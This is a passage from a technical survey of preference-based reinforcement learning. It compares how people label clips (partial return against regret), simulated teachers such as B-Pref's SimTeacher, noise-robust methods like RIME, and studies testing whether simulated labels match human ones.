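In the first experiment, participants saw the partial return or the regret of each clip, but nobody told them to use the number. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating the number requires the true reward.

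In the second, participants learned to work out either the "score so far" (the partial return) or the "biggest possible final score". When two clips start in the same place, the one with the higher possible final score has the lower regret. Participants practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs by answering which path scored higher on the measure they had learned. In a follow-up, participants learned the rule on the delivery map and then labelled pairs on a space-themed map with different rewards.

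The last intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judgments based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judgments based on regret.

The table gives the share of labels that matched the intended rule.

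| Intervention | Intended rule | People (control group) | Match in control group | Match after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 (42) | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 (42) | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train | Partial return | 10 (10) | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train | Regret | 10 (10) | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, then change map | Partial return | 10 (10) | 60.0% | 86.3% |
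| Train, then change map | Regret | 10 (10) | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 (9) | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 (9) | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four experiments, the control groups' labels matched regret better than partial return. This was true even in the training and question experiments, where these participants had seen the "score so far" during practice and had learned nothing about regret. People were already judging decisions, which helps explain why asking them about decision-making made no difference.

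Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the new map. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. On seven-point scales, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than people trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2). They also rated themselves worse at working out the measure they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0).

The researchers also tried rewording the question on a map with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, with ten people per group. A good decision can have a bad outcome on this map, so they separated regret from a third rule, based on what the van earned and where it actually ended up. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" raised agreement with this outcome-based rule from 67.8% to 69.4%. The question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Neither change was statistically significant.

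The experiments were small, with ten people or fewer supplying all the labels in most groups. The significance tests treat each label as an independent observation, so one or two unusual participants could strongly affect the results. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks.

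In most cases, the intervention also led to better learned rewards, which produced near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from the control group's labels. The clearest exception was training people to judge by partial return. Their labels followed that rule well, but the partial return model still learned poor rewards from them.

One objection is that teaching people to give answers that suit the algorithm defeats the purpose of the labels, which is to reveal what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change only the rule by which a person turns their reward into a choice, not the reward itself. They add that even a perfect model of how people naturally choose might be harder to learn from than a rule selected for the purpose.

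They also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people the rewards more thoroughly. If so, one group's labels should have been the easiest to predict under both rules. Instead, in the three main experiments, each group's labels fitted best under the rule the group had been steered towards.

This is a good answer for the delivery task, where the researchers supplied the reward. It is less convincing for people with wishes of their own, because nobody can check whether the training leaves those wishes unchanged. The participants' opinions of the rules also raise some concern. They were asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, and people trained on partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Some of the partial return labels evidently recorded which path had the higher sum rather than which one the participant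 preferred.

Participants could add up a score because they knew what everything was worth, even on the space map. In ordinary use, people aren't given these values. Rewording the question avoids this practical problem, but it worked only for partial return, and the gain was about ten percentage points.

All of this concerns tasks with many steps. Most language model training compares complete responses, each of which counts as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the standard method can be derived from either rule in that case. They expect the choice of rule to matter more as developers train models on longer sequences of decisions.

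### What people believe the agent can do

Regret compares a clip to perfect behaviour and assumes perfect behaviour after the clip ends. People know that real agents fall short of this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one.

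Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inland road is worth 6 to any driver, the cliff road is worth 10 to a driver who stays on it, and going over the edge is worth −50. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but a driver who goes over 30% of the time can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 there and should stay inland. A person who believes the car is perfect will prefer the clip on the cliff road, and a clumsy car trained on that label will learn to take the cliff road, where it goes over the edge 30% of the time.

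In the *belief-based* model, the person judges each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as the person expects. The regret formula then uses the value of that expected behaviour instead of $V^*$. The best belief is the one whose labels on the available pairs produce the best trained agent. If labels are unlimited and free of mistakes, and the agent can learn any behaviour, the person should expect the agent to act optimally. Otherwise, a different belief may be better.

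Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If the person misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, then

$$J_{\text{trained}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{best}}-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1 can cost up to 100, because in the worst case the agent repeats the bad action forever. An error too small to change any label costs nothing. The proof assumes one-step clips, labels without mistakes and an agent that obeys every label, so it shows how a wrong belief can do harm but says little about how much harm to expect in practice.

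They tested the idea with artificial labels on a seven-by-seven grid, where two cliff squares lie on the direct route to the goal. The agent moved at random some percentage of the time, and the simulated labeller assumed a value for that percentage, which could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Random moves the labeller assumed | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
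|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent made 10% random moves, the labeller did better by assuming perfection. Being closer to the truth didn't reliably help either. With an agent that moved at random half the time, a labeller who assumed 10% did worse than one who assumed 0%. The results support the weaker claim that assuming perfection can be a mistake with an unreliable agent.

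The human study used clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers analysed 46 per group and used only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

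People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Watching a crash may also make people warier of fast driving in general, whatever they think of this car. The participants' written comments are some evidence against that explanation, since those who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably.

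Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. Showing the latest behaviour could mislead labellers early in training, when it gives a poor idea of what the finished agent will be able to do.

### When labels are plentiful

In the earlier example of the agent three steps from its goal, suppose that people judge by regret while the reward model assumes partial return. A step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. The reward model can match the labels perfectly by giving these steps rewards of 0 and −2, although the true reward for both is −1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Knox and others that, in general, a reward learned under this mismatch measures how much worse each action is than the best one available.

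The learned reward describes which moves were right on the original map, not what the person values. This does little harm on that map, and can even help, because the agent only has to choose the step with the higher reward. But if somebody moves the goal to the other side of the agent, the learned reward still sends the agent to the old location, while the true reward, 10 for reaching the goal and −1 per step, leads it to the new one. More labels from the old map would only make the agent go to the old location more reliably.

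A second problem arises even when people follow partial return exactly, because labels on clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward. A reward raised from −1 to +1 per step fits these labels equally well, but an agent that earns 1 for every step does best by never reaching the goal. Pairs in which one clip ends early can rule this out, because a constant added to every step counts fewer times in the shorter clip.

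This probably explains why training people on partial return failed to produce good rewards. The clips in that experiment came from random moves, and the data lacked some of the pairs needed to determine the constant. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificially labelled pairs in which one van reached the destination early, the partial return model did better with every group's labels. The regret model doesn't have this weakness, because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes the regrets. Knox and colleagues prove that, if people judge by regret, unlimited labels always lead to a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

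When people judge by partial return, perfectly accurate labels can be less informative than labels with occasional mistakes. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and declining it pays nothing. Someone who compares the outcomes without mistakes ranks winning first, declining second and losing last. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then lose money on average, so no number of these labels can show whether the agent should gamble. Occasional mistakes would help because people make more of them when two outcomes are close in value, so the error rate gives information about the size of the prize. Labels from simulated teachers that always choose the higher partial return lack this information.

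## How do simulated teachers produce their labels?

Simulating the teacher saves a lot of time. Some of the robot-arm experiments in B-Pref use 20,000 labels per run. A person would need 17 to 28 hours to provide that many, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured. Lee and colleagues also repeated their runs ten times with each teacher. A program answers immediately and costs almost nothing to run. Other researchers can also test a new method on the same teacher years later.

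Because the true reward is known, Lee and colleagues can report the *normalised return*, which is the agent's true return divided by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A value of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as training on the true reward. For the robot-arm tasks, they use the success rate instead.

Earlier studies mostly used an oracle teacher, which always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote SimTeacher, a short program with five settings that introduce human-like faults.

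### Inside SimTeacher

SimTeacher receives two clips along with the true reward at every step, and then does the following:

1. It adds up the rewards in each clip. If both totals are below the *skip threshold*, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth encouraging.
2. If the totals differ by less than the *equal threshold*, it calls a tie and returns the label (0.5, 0.5).
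3. Otherwise it chooses a clip at random, with odds that favour the better one.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability $\epsilon$, to imitate accidental errors.

The odds in step 3 come from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[G(\sigma^1)-G(\sigma^2)]\big)},\qquad G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the clip, $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is the *rationality constant*. When $\beta = 0$, the teacher chooses either clip with equal probability. As $\beta$ grows, the probability that it chooses the clip with the higher $G$ approaches 1.

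Lee and colleagues chose a discount $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of early steps to imitate a person who mainly remembers the end of a clip. An agent's discount factor instead reduces the weight of later rewards.

As in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the random choice in step 3 produces wrong labels mainly when the two clips have similar rewards. Step 4 reverses labels at the same rate for all pairs that reach it, even if one clip shows a robot walking and the other shows a robot lying on its back.

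A skip threshold of 0 turns off step 1 only if rewards are never negative. In the delivery task from the previous section, most steps lose money, so SimTeacher would discard most pairs at that setting.

### Six teachers

B-Pref uses six versions of the program. Each of the other five differs from the oracle in one setting.

| Teacher | Setting that differs from the oracle | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Unlimited rationality constant, no discounting, no reversals, thresholds of 0 |
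| Stoc (for "stochastic") | Rationality constant | 1 |
| Mistake | Probability of a reversal | 0.1 |
| Skip | Skip threshold | Adapts to the agent |
| Equal | Equal threshold | Adapts to the agent |
| Myopic | Discount | 0.9 |

The paper's appendix lists a reversal probability of 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the oracle. The 0 is apparently a misprint, since the main text gives 0.1 and later papers cite the benchmark for its results with 10% wrong labels.

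The thresholds adapt because rewards are on different scales in different environments, so a fixed number could discard nearly every pair in one task and none in another. Lee and colleagues set the threshold to a tenth of what the current agent earns, on average, over the length of a clip:

$$\delta=0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's average return per episode. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a clip lasts 50, and the agent currently earns 600 per episode. An average clip earns 30, so the threshold is 3. The Equal teacher calls a tie if the two clips are within 3 of each other, and the Skip teacher discards the pair if both earn less than 3. Earlier in training, when the agent earned only 20 per episode, the threshold was 0.1.

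### When the same setting means different things

Lee and colleagues adapted the thresholds to the scale of the reward, but they set the Stoc teacher's rationality constant to 1 in every environment, so its error rate depends on that scale. If one clip's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, the teacher prefers the better clip 62% of the time. If another environment gives ten times as much reward for the same behaviour, the difference is 5 and the teacher prefers the better clip 99% of the time.

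Clip length has a similar effect. B-Pref uses clips of 50 steps for the walking robots and 25 for the robot arm. A robot that earns 0.02 more per step is ahead by 1 after 50 steps but by only 0.5 after 25. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the Stoc teacher disagreed with the oracle in each environment, so a bigger drop in performance on one task may only mean that its labels were noisier.

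The Myopic teacher's discount of 0.9 is also stronger than it may sound. The last step of a clip has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. Over 50 steps, the weights add up to

$$\frac{1-0.9^{50}}{1-0.9}\approx 9.95,$$

and the last ten add up to 6.51, which is 65% of the total. The whole first half of the clip has less than 7%.

Suppose one robot walks for 40 steps and stands still for the last 10, while another stands still for 40 steps and walks for the last 10. If each step of walking earns a reward of 1, the oracle prefers the first robot by 40 to 10. The Myopic teacher prefers the second by 6.5 to 3.4, and since it has no randomness, it gives this answer every time.

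### What the benchmark found

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which is their updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. Two tasks used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped. In the other two, from Meta-world, a simulated robot arm had to press a button or sweep a ball into a hole.

PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that give random wrong answers. Discarding pairs, as Skip does, or calling ties, as Equal does, did little harm. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most environments.

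On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers led to better results than the oracle. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in *RIME* when they reran PEBBLE on this robot. PEBBLE earned 620 per episode with the oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. But the returns varied widely across the five runs, and MRN, another method that builds on PEBBLE, did slightly better with the oracle than with Equal or Skip.

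One likely explanation for the Equal result is that an oracle's labels exaggerate small differences. The oracle gives the same label whether a clip is better by 0.01 or by 30, and fitting that label pushes the two predicted returns apart. A tie label indicates that the clips are about equally good, which provides some of the information about the size of differences that perfectly accurate labels lack, as described in the previous section.

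A simple remedy for wrong labels is *label smoothing*, which replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). With the original label, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between the clips grows. Smoothing puts the lowest loss at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, so a single wrong label no longer pushes the gap ever wider. Lee and colleagues tried this with PEBBLE on Walker, using 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, and found only marginal gains. Cheng and colleagues tested it with 30% wrong labels. Walker's return was 425 with smoothing and 431 without, and the success rate for pressing the button rose only from 22% to 28%. Smoothing weakens all labels equally, so the wrong ones still train the model to prefer the wrong clip.

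### RIME: filtering out wrong labels

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, builds on PEBBLE and tries to identify and remove wrong labels. Work in other areas of deep learning has observed that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so RIME treats a label as suspect if it strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction.

For each label, RIME computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a label without a tie, this is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the teacher's choice. The result determines what happens to the label:

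- If the divergence is below a lower threshold, RIME trains on the label as it is.
- If it is above an upper threshold of 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9, RIME reverses the label. This happens when the reward model gave the teacher's choice a probability of less than one in a thousand.
- If it is in between, RIME leaves the label out of that update.

The lower threshold comes from a proof. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and the wrong answer a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so the loss on a wrong label is at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$. If $\rho$ is 0.2, wrong labels have a loss of at least 1.7, so the two groups are easy to separate. Once $\rho$ exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, the groups can overlap. The proof helps only if the reward model already fits the correct labels well, which isn't true early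 in training.

RIME deals with this in two ways. It adds a margin to the threshold, large at first and shrinking over time, so that it doesn't discard correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour. It also gives the reward model a *warm start* by training it to predict the artificial reward for exploring during PEBBLE's initial exploration phase, so the model isn't random when the first labels arrive.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method mainly with the Mistake teacher at different error rates. The table combines their results for RIME and PEBBLE when both received the same number of labels. The results are returns for the two walking robots and success rates for the robot arm.

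| Task | Labels | 10% wrong (RIME / PEBBLE) | 20% wrong (RIME / PEBBLE) | 30% wrong (RIME / PEBBLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 909 / 749 | 806 / 490 | 493 / 230 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484 / 292 | 400 / 171 | 117 / 125 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 99.9% / 93.1% | 92.2% / 21.6% | 38.8% / 17.8% |
| Hammer in a screw | 20,000 | 46.5% / 36.6% | 41.2% / 20.0% | 1.8% / 15.7% |

RIME did better than PEBBLE in every case with 10% or 20% wrong labels, although the hammer results varied so much between the five runs that the difference there could be chance. At 30%, RIME was no better on two of the four tasks. With twice as many labels it recovered, reaching 301 on Quadruped and 80% on the button task, against 165 and 22% for PEBBLE. On the Cheetah robot, the two methods had nearly the same average across all the error rates in the main experiment.

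More labels can't compensate for very high error rates. With 1,000 labels on Walker, RIME's return was 498 when 40% of them were wrong and 164 when 45% were. With 10,000 labels, these returns rose only to 555 and 312. At a 50% error rate, the labels are random and contain no information, yet RIME still reached 217 with 10,000 of them. PEBBLE did little better at a 30% error rate, with a return of 230.

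A simpler filter, which discards the labels with the largest loss up to a maximum share, did almost as well as RIME on one task. When 30% of the labels were wrong, it raised PEBBLE's success rate on the button task from 22% to 74%. However, Cheng and colleagues set the maximum share to 30%, the true error rate, which someone working with real people wouldn't know.

In a small test of RIME with human teachers, five students with no background in robotics each gave it 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They gave PEBBLE the same number, and did not know which clip came from which method. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

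This result is surprisingly good, considering how poorly RIME performed on other robots when 40% of labels were randomly reversed. The tasks differ, but one possible reason is that people's errors aren't random. If the students mostly disagreed with the expert reward on pairs that were nearly equal, or had a reasonable idea of their own about what makes a good backflip, their labels would contain much more information than you'd expect from the error rate. Cheng and colleagues call for research into how the noise in human labels differs from B-Pref's.

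### Newer methods for unreliable labels

*TREND* (2025) uses three reward models that filter labels for one another, and a few expert demonstrations. It reports high success rates on Meta-world tasks when up to 40% of the labels are wrong. The demonstrations give the agent information that doesn't depend on the labels, so its results aren't directly comparable with RIME's.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry fit with a learned summary of all the preferred clips together and rewards the agent for behaving similarly, so any single wrong label matters less. Its performance is fairly steady at lower error rates but deteriorates at 40%, as does that of the methods it was compared with. *RoDiF* (2026) applies robust training to diffusion policies, which are robot controllers that produce an action by gradually refining random noise.

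Instead of judging each label separately, a method can judge the person who gave it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, multiply the difference in predicted returns by a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each annotator $k$:

$$P_k(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha_k\,[\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)]\big)}.$$

The method learns a value for each annotator along with the reward. An annotator who answers at random should end up with a value near 0 and have little influence. One who consistently gives the wrong answer gets a negative value, which makes their labels useful. Hosseini and colleagues report better results than PEBBLE and RIME on four control tasks when some annotators were adversarial.

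The formula is ambiguous because reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves its predictions unchanged. The method resolves this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. In tests on artificial data that met this condition, it chose the correct sign about 99% of the time.

The method treats a person with unusual tastes as an adversary. If most people like a fast robot and one person likes a slow one, it will give that person a negative trust value and count their labels as evidence for speed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* by sorting users into groups with similar preferences and learning one reward per group. Pooling labels within a group still averages out some of the noise, and people who prefer slow robots can have their own policy if there are enough groups.

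### What the simulation leaves out

SimTeacher is equally likely to reverse its label on every pair that it doesn't skip or mark as tied. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors that depend on the pair. They trained RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with 10% to 40% wrong labels, and concentrated the errors on certain pairs, such as those where the movements looked similar or the reward model's predictions were least certain. Some tests combined two of these criteria.

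With 10% wrong labels, targeted errors led to lower average returns than random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but some were large at higher error rates. On Cheetah with 40% wrong labels, RIME's return was 309 when the errors were random and 2 when they were on the pairs the reward model was least certain about.

RIME's filter can't catch wrong labels on pairs where the reward model predicts an even split, because both possible labels then have a divergence of 0.69. Cheng and colleagues report that the lower threshold on Walker settled at 0.97. Both labels fall below that threshold, so RIME would accept either one. Real people can't see which pairs the reward model is uncertain about, so this experiment is more of a stress test than a model of human error.

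People are more plausibly wrong about similar clips than at random, and such errors can do less harm. On Walker with 40% wrong labels, RIME scored 360 when errors were more likely on clips with similar movements, compared with 120 when they were random. Mislabeling two clips of nearly equal quality misleads the reward model only slightly. In another experiment, a small vision-language model mislabeled 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task, mostly when the two images looked alike. The agent still learned the task far better than it did from random errors at the same rate.

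The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the errors will do. Li and colleagues left tests with people to future work, so their experiments don't show which of these patterns is realistic. Their results for RIME also differ from those originally reported. With 30% random errors on Walker, they measured a return of 363, about half of the 741 that Cheng and colleagues reported, apparently using the same number of labels.

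Random reversals also can't reproduce some human data. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, 60% of the human labels in one dataset of a simulated hand manipulating a pen contradict the true reward, and 55% do in another. Random errors would only bring this rate toward 50%, where the labels carry no information. A rate clearly above 50% suggests that people were systematically judging by something other than the benchmark's reward. SimTeacher can't simulate this except by giving more weight to the end of a clip, and it has no setting for judging by regret.

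The program also has no memory and never gets tired. Suppose a person's error rate rises steadily from 2% to 18% over a session. The average is 10%, the same as the Mistake teacher's, but most of the errors affect the later clips, which show the agent at its best and matter most for the final improvements.

People may also become stricter as the agent improves, or change their minds about what they want. In SimTeacher, only the adaptive threshold changes during training, and the underlying reward stays fixed. If a person who has been rewarding speed starts to care about energy use, their new labels will contradict the reward model, and a filter like RIME's may discard or even reverse them. A benchmark with a fixed reward can't reveal this problem, because a label that contradicts a well-trained reward model in that setting usually is a mistake.

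Real people can have several faults at once. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to measure its effect separately, and they point out that the program can easily combine them. The effects wouldn't simply add up. Suppose one robot earns 0.1 more than another at each of 50 steps. The total difference is 5, so the Stoc teacher prefers the better robot 99% of the time, and the Myopic teacher always prefers it. But a teacher with both settings picks the worse robot 27% of the time, because discounting shrinks the difference to about 1.

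## Do results from simulated teachers hold with real people?

To find out whether a result holds with people, researchers have to train the same agent once on a program's labels and once on human labels, and keep everything else the same. Few have done this, because it takes a lot of human time. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest attempts.

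### Fifty people per pair

The researchers trained the two-legged Walker robot to stand, walk and run, using a method that closely follows PEBBLE. Every 20,000 steps, they showed a crowd 200 pairs of clips, and fifty people judged each pair. They could pick either clip as the better example of the task, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded the pairs with a majority label of "cannot tell" (at most 27 per round) and trained the reward model on 100 of the others. Labelling stopped after ten rounds, but the agent trained for another 310,000 steps.

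The simulated teacher was an oracle, with none of the human-like faults that SimTeacher can add. The table gives normalised returns averaged over ten runs. The returns in the second and third rows are also averaged over that whole stretch of training.

| | Stand (human / simulated) | Walk (human / simulated) | Run (human / simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
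| Up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

While labels were still coming in, agents trained on human labels and agents trained on simulated labels performed almost equally well. After the labels stopped, the agents trained on simulated labels did better on all three tasks. The gap was largest on the standing task, where the agents trained on human labels stayed at about 60% of the return achieved by training on the true reward.

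After the first round of labelling, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the program's labels. The first round is the cleanest comparison in the study because the crowd and the program labelled the same clips. In later rounds the clips differed because the agents had already diverged. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. The crowd called some pairs equal, while the program, which compares exact totals, never did. This fits the B-Pref results on Quadruped, where a teacher that called close pairs equal led to better results than the oracle. However, the paper gives no spread for the first-round returns, so some of the advantage may be chance. The 1.01 for running is also less impressive than it looks, since an agent trained on the true reward has probably barely learned to run by then.

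In that first round, the crowd's label matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch, so the other 42% of running pairs can include ties as well as opposite preferences. Running had the lowest match but also the smallest difference in return. Metcalf and colleagues conclude from this that two sets of labels can produce similar agents without matching closely.

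### Why the human-trained agents fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to guide an agent once it behaves almost as it should. But agreement among the crowd increased during training, with Fleiss' kappa rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Elsewhere in the paper, Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons became easier.

Alternatively, people may have agreed with each other but not with the benchmark. Suppose everyone accepts a robot with bent knees as standing, but the benchmark gives that posture only 60% of the full reward. An agent that satisfied everyone perfectly would then have a normalised return of about 0.6. The standing results look rather like this. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, more than on the walking or running pairs. But over training as a whole, their labels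 matched the program's least on standing.

The walking task shows how such a difference can arise. Metcalf and colleagues took their instructions for this task from Christiano and colleagues, who had told contractors to prefer the robot that moves further to the right and, if they tied, the one whose centre is higher. The instructions don't rule out running, and the robot trained on the crowd's labels ran, with both feet off the ground at once.

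We can't tell from the returns which explanation is right, because the researchers scored every agent with the same reward that had produced the simulated labels. Any difference between people's preferences and that reward lowers the human-trained agent's score, even if people would be happy with its behaviour. In a fairer test, people would also say which of the two trained robots they prefer.

A third possible explanation is that the reward model was inaccurate for behaviour that no label covered. The gap opened after labelling ended, when both kinds of agent were maximising a fixed reward model and reaching such behaviour. Further rounds of human labels might have corrected the reward model, but the experiment didn't include any.

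Keeping only the pairs people agreed on should have helped if inconsistent labels were the problem, but when Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first-round labels, it improved returns only for running. The 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave returns of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, against 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for a random 100. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement did worst, at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87. This is a weak test of filtering because only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so people disagreed on most of the pairs in the high-agreement set. Filtering might work better in later rounds, when there are more clear cases to choose from.

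### Ten runs, one crowd

The ten runs with human labels each used a different random selection of 100 pairs per round, but they all drew on the same labels, so they weren't independent experiments. The crowd's 2,033 members gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total, which is roughly the number needed to label one set of clips per task. Any two runs therefore had at least half their labels in common, on average. The spread between runs after the last round was only 0.03 on each task, but a different crowd, or clips from a different agent, could have changed the result by more than that.

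The labels are also better than an ordinary user could give, because a majority vote among fifty people removes most careless mistakes. Such a vote takes 100,000 answers per task, or 83 to 139 hours of work at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. One person's labels would be noisier, especially in the first round, when people hardly agreed.

### Three things that might transfer

In their abstract, Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the results justify using simulated teachers to develop methods and to test their components. At the end of the paper, they warn that conclusions drawn with such teachers may not generalise to people, although they expect them to hold until the last round of labels. Whether simulated teachers are good enough depends on what somebody wants to learn from them:

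- *Absolute performance* transfers if an agent reaches about the same return with human labels as with simulated ones.
- *The ranking of methods* transfers if the method that does better with a simulated teacher also does better with people.
- *The effect of a design choice* transfers if a particular change to a method, such as giving the reward model a memory, helps by about as much with people as it does in simulation.

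Metcalf and colleagues trained a single method with simulated and human teachers and measured only its absolute performance. They did not compare how a change to the method affects performance with each kind of teacher, so their results provide little evidence about whether simulated teachers are suitable for developing methods.

Other studies fill part of this gap. The oldest comparison is in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) tested three kinds of reward model with both human and simulated teachers. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo et al., 2023) proposed DPPO, which trains the policy directly on preferences, much as DPO does for language models. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim et al., 2026) proposed VOTP,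 which needs only ten labelled pairs.

| Study | Source of the human labels | Human labels per task | Methods tested with both teachers | Runs with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, and an author for two robots | 700 (robots), 5,500 (Atari) | 1 | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues | The authors | 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 8 |
| An and colleagues | Kim and colleagues' labels, plus new ones | 100 to 500 | 3 | 5 |
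| Metcalf and colleagues | Majority of 50 people | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Luu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues' labels, plus four people without a robotics background | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues' study and the two that rely on it all compare human and simulated teachers offline, using a fixed store of behaviour. Nobody labelled clips from an improving agent for these comparisons, so they can't show the late divergence that Metcalf and colleagues found.

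### Absolute performance

Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient as simulated labels and equally efficient on simulated robot tasks, depending on the task. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often achieved roughly what 3,300 simulated labels did. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

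On two tasks, agents learned better from people's labels than from the simulated teacher's. Contractors who judged the four-legged Ant robot were told to put standing upright first, and this guided the agent better than the small bonus for staying upright in the benchmark's reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any reward to learn from. The contractors preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed even the one trained on the true reward.

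Each of these human results is from a single run, while the simulated results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Chance could account for many of the smaller differences. Christiano and colleagues had also removed the penalty for large joint forces from the robots' rewards, because a person watching a clip can't see the forces. This removed one way in which human and simulated labels could disagree.

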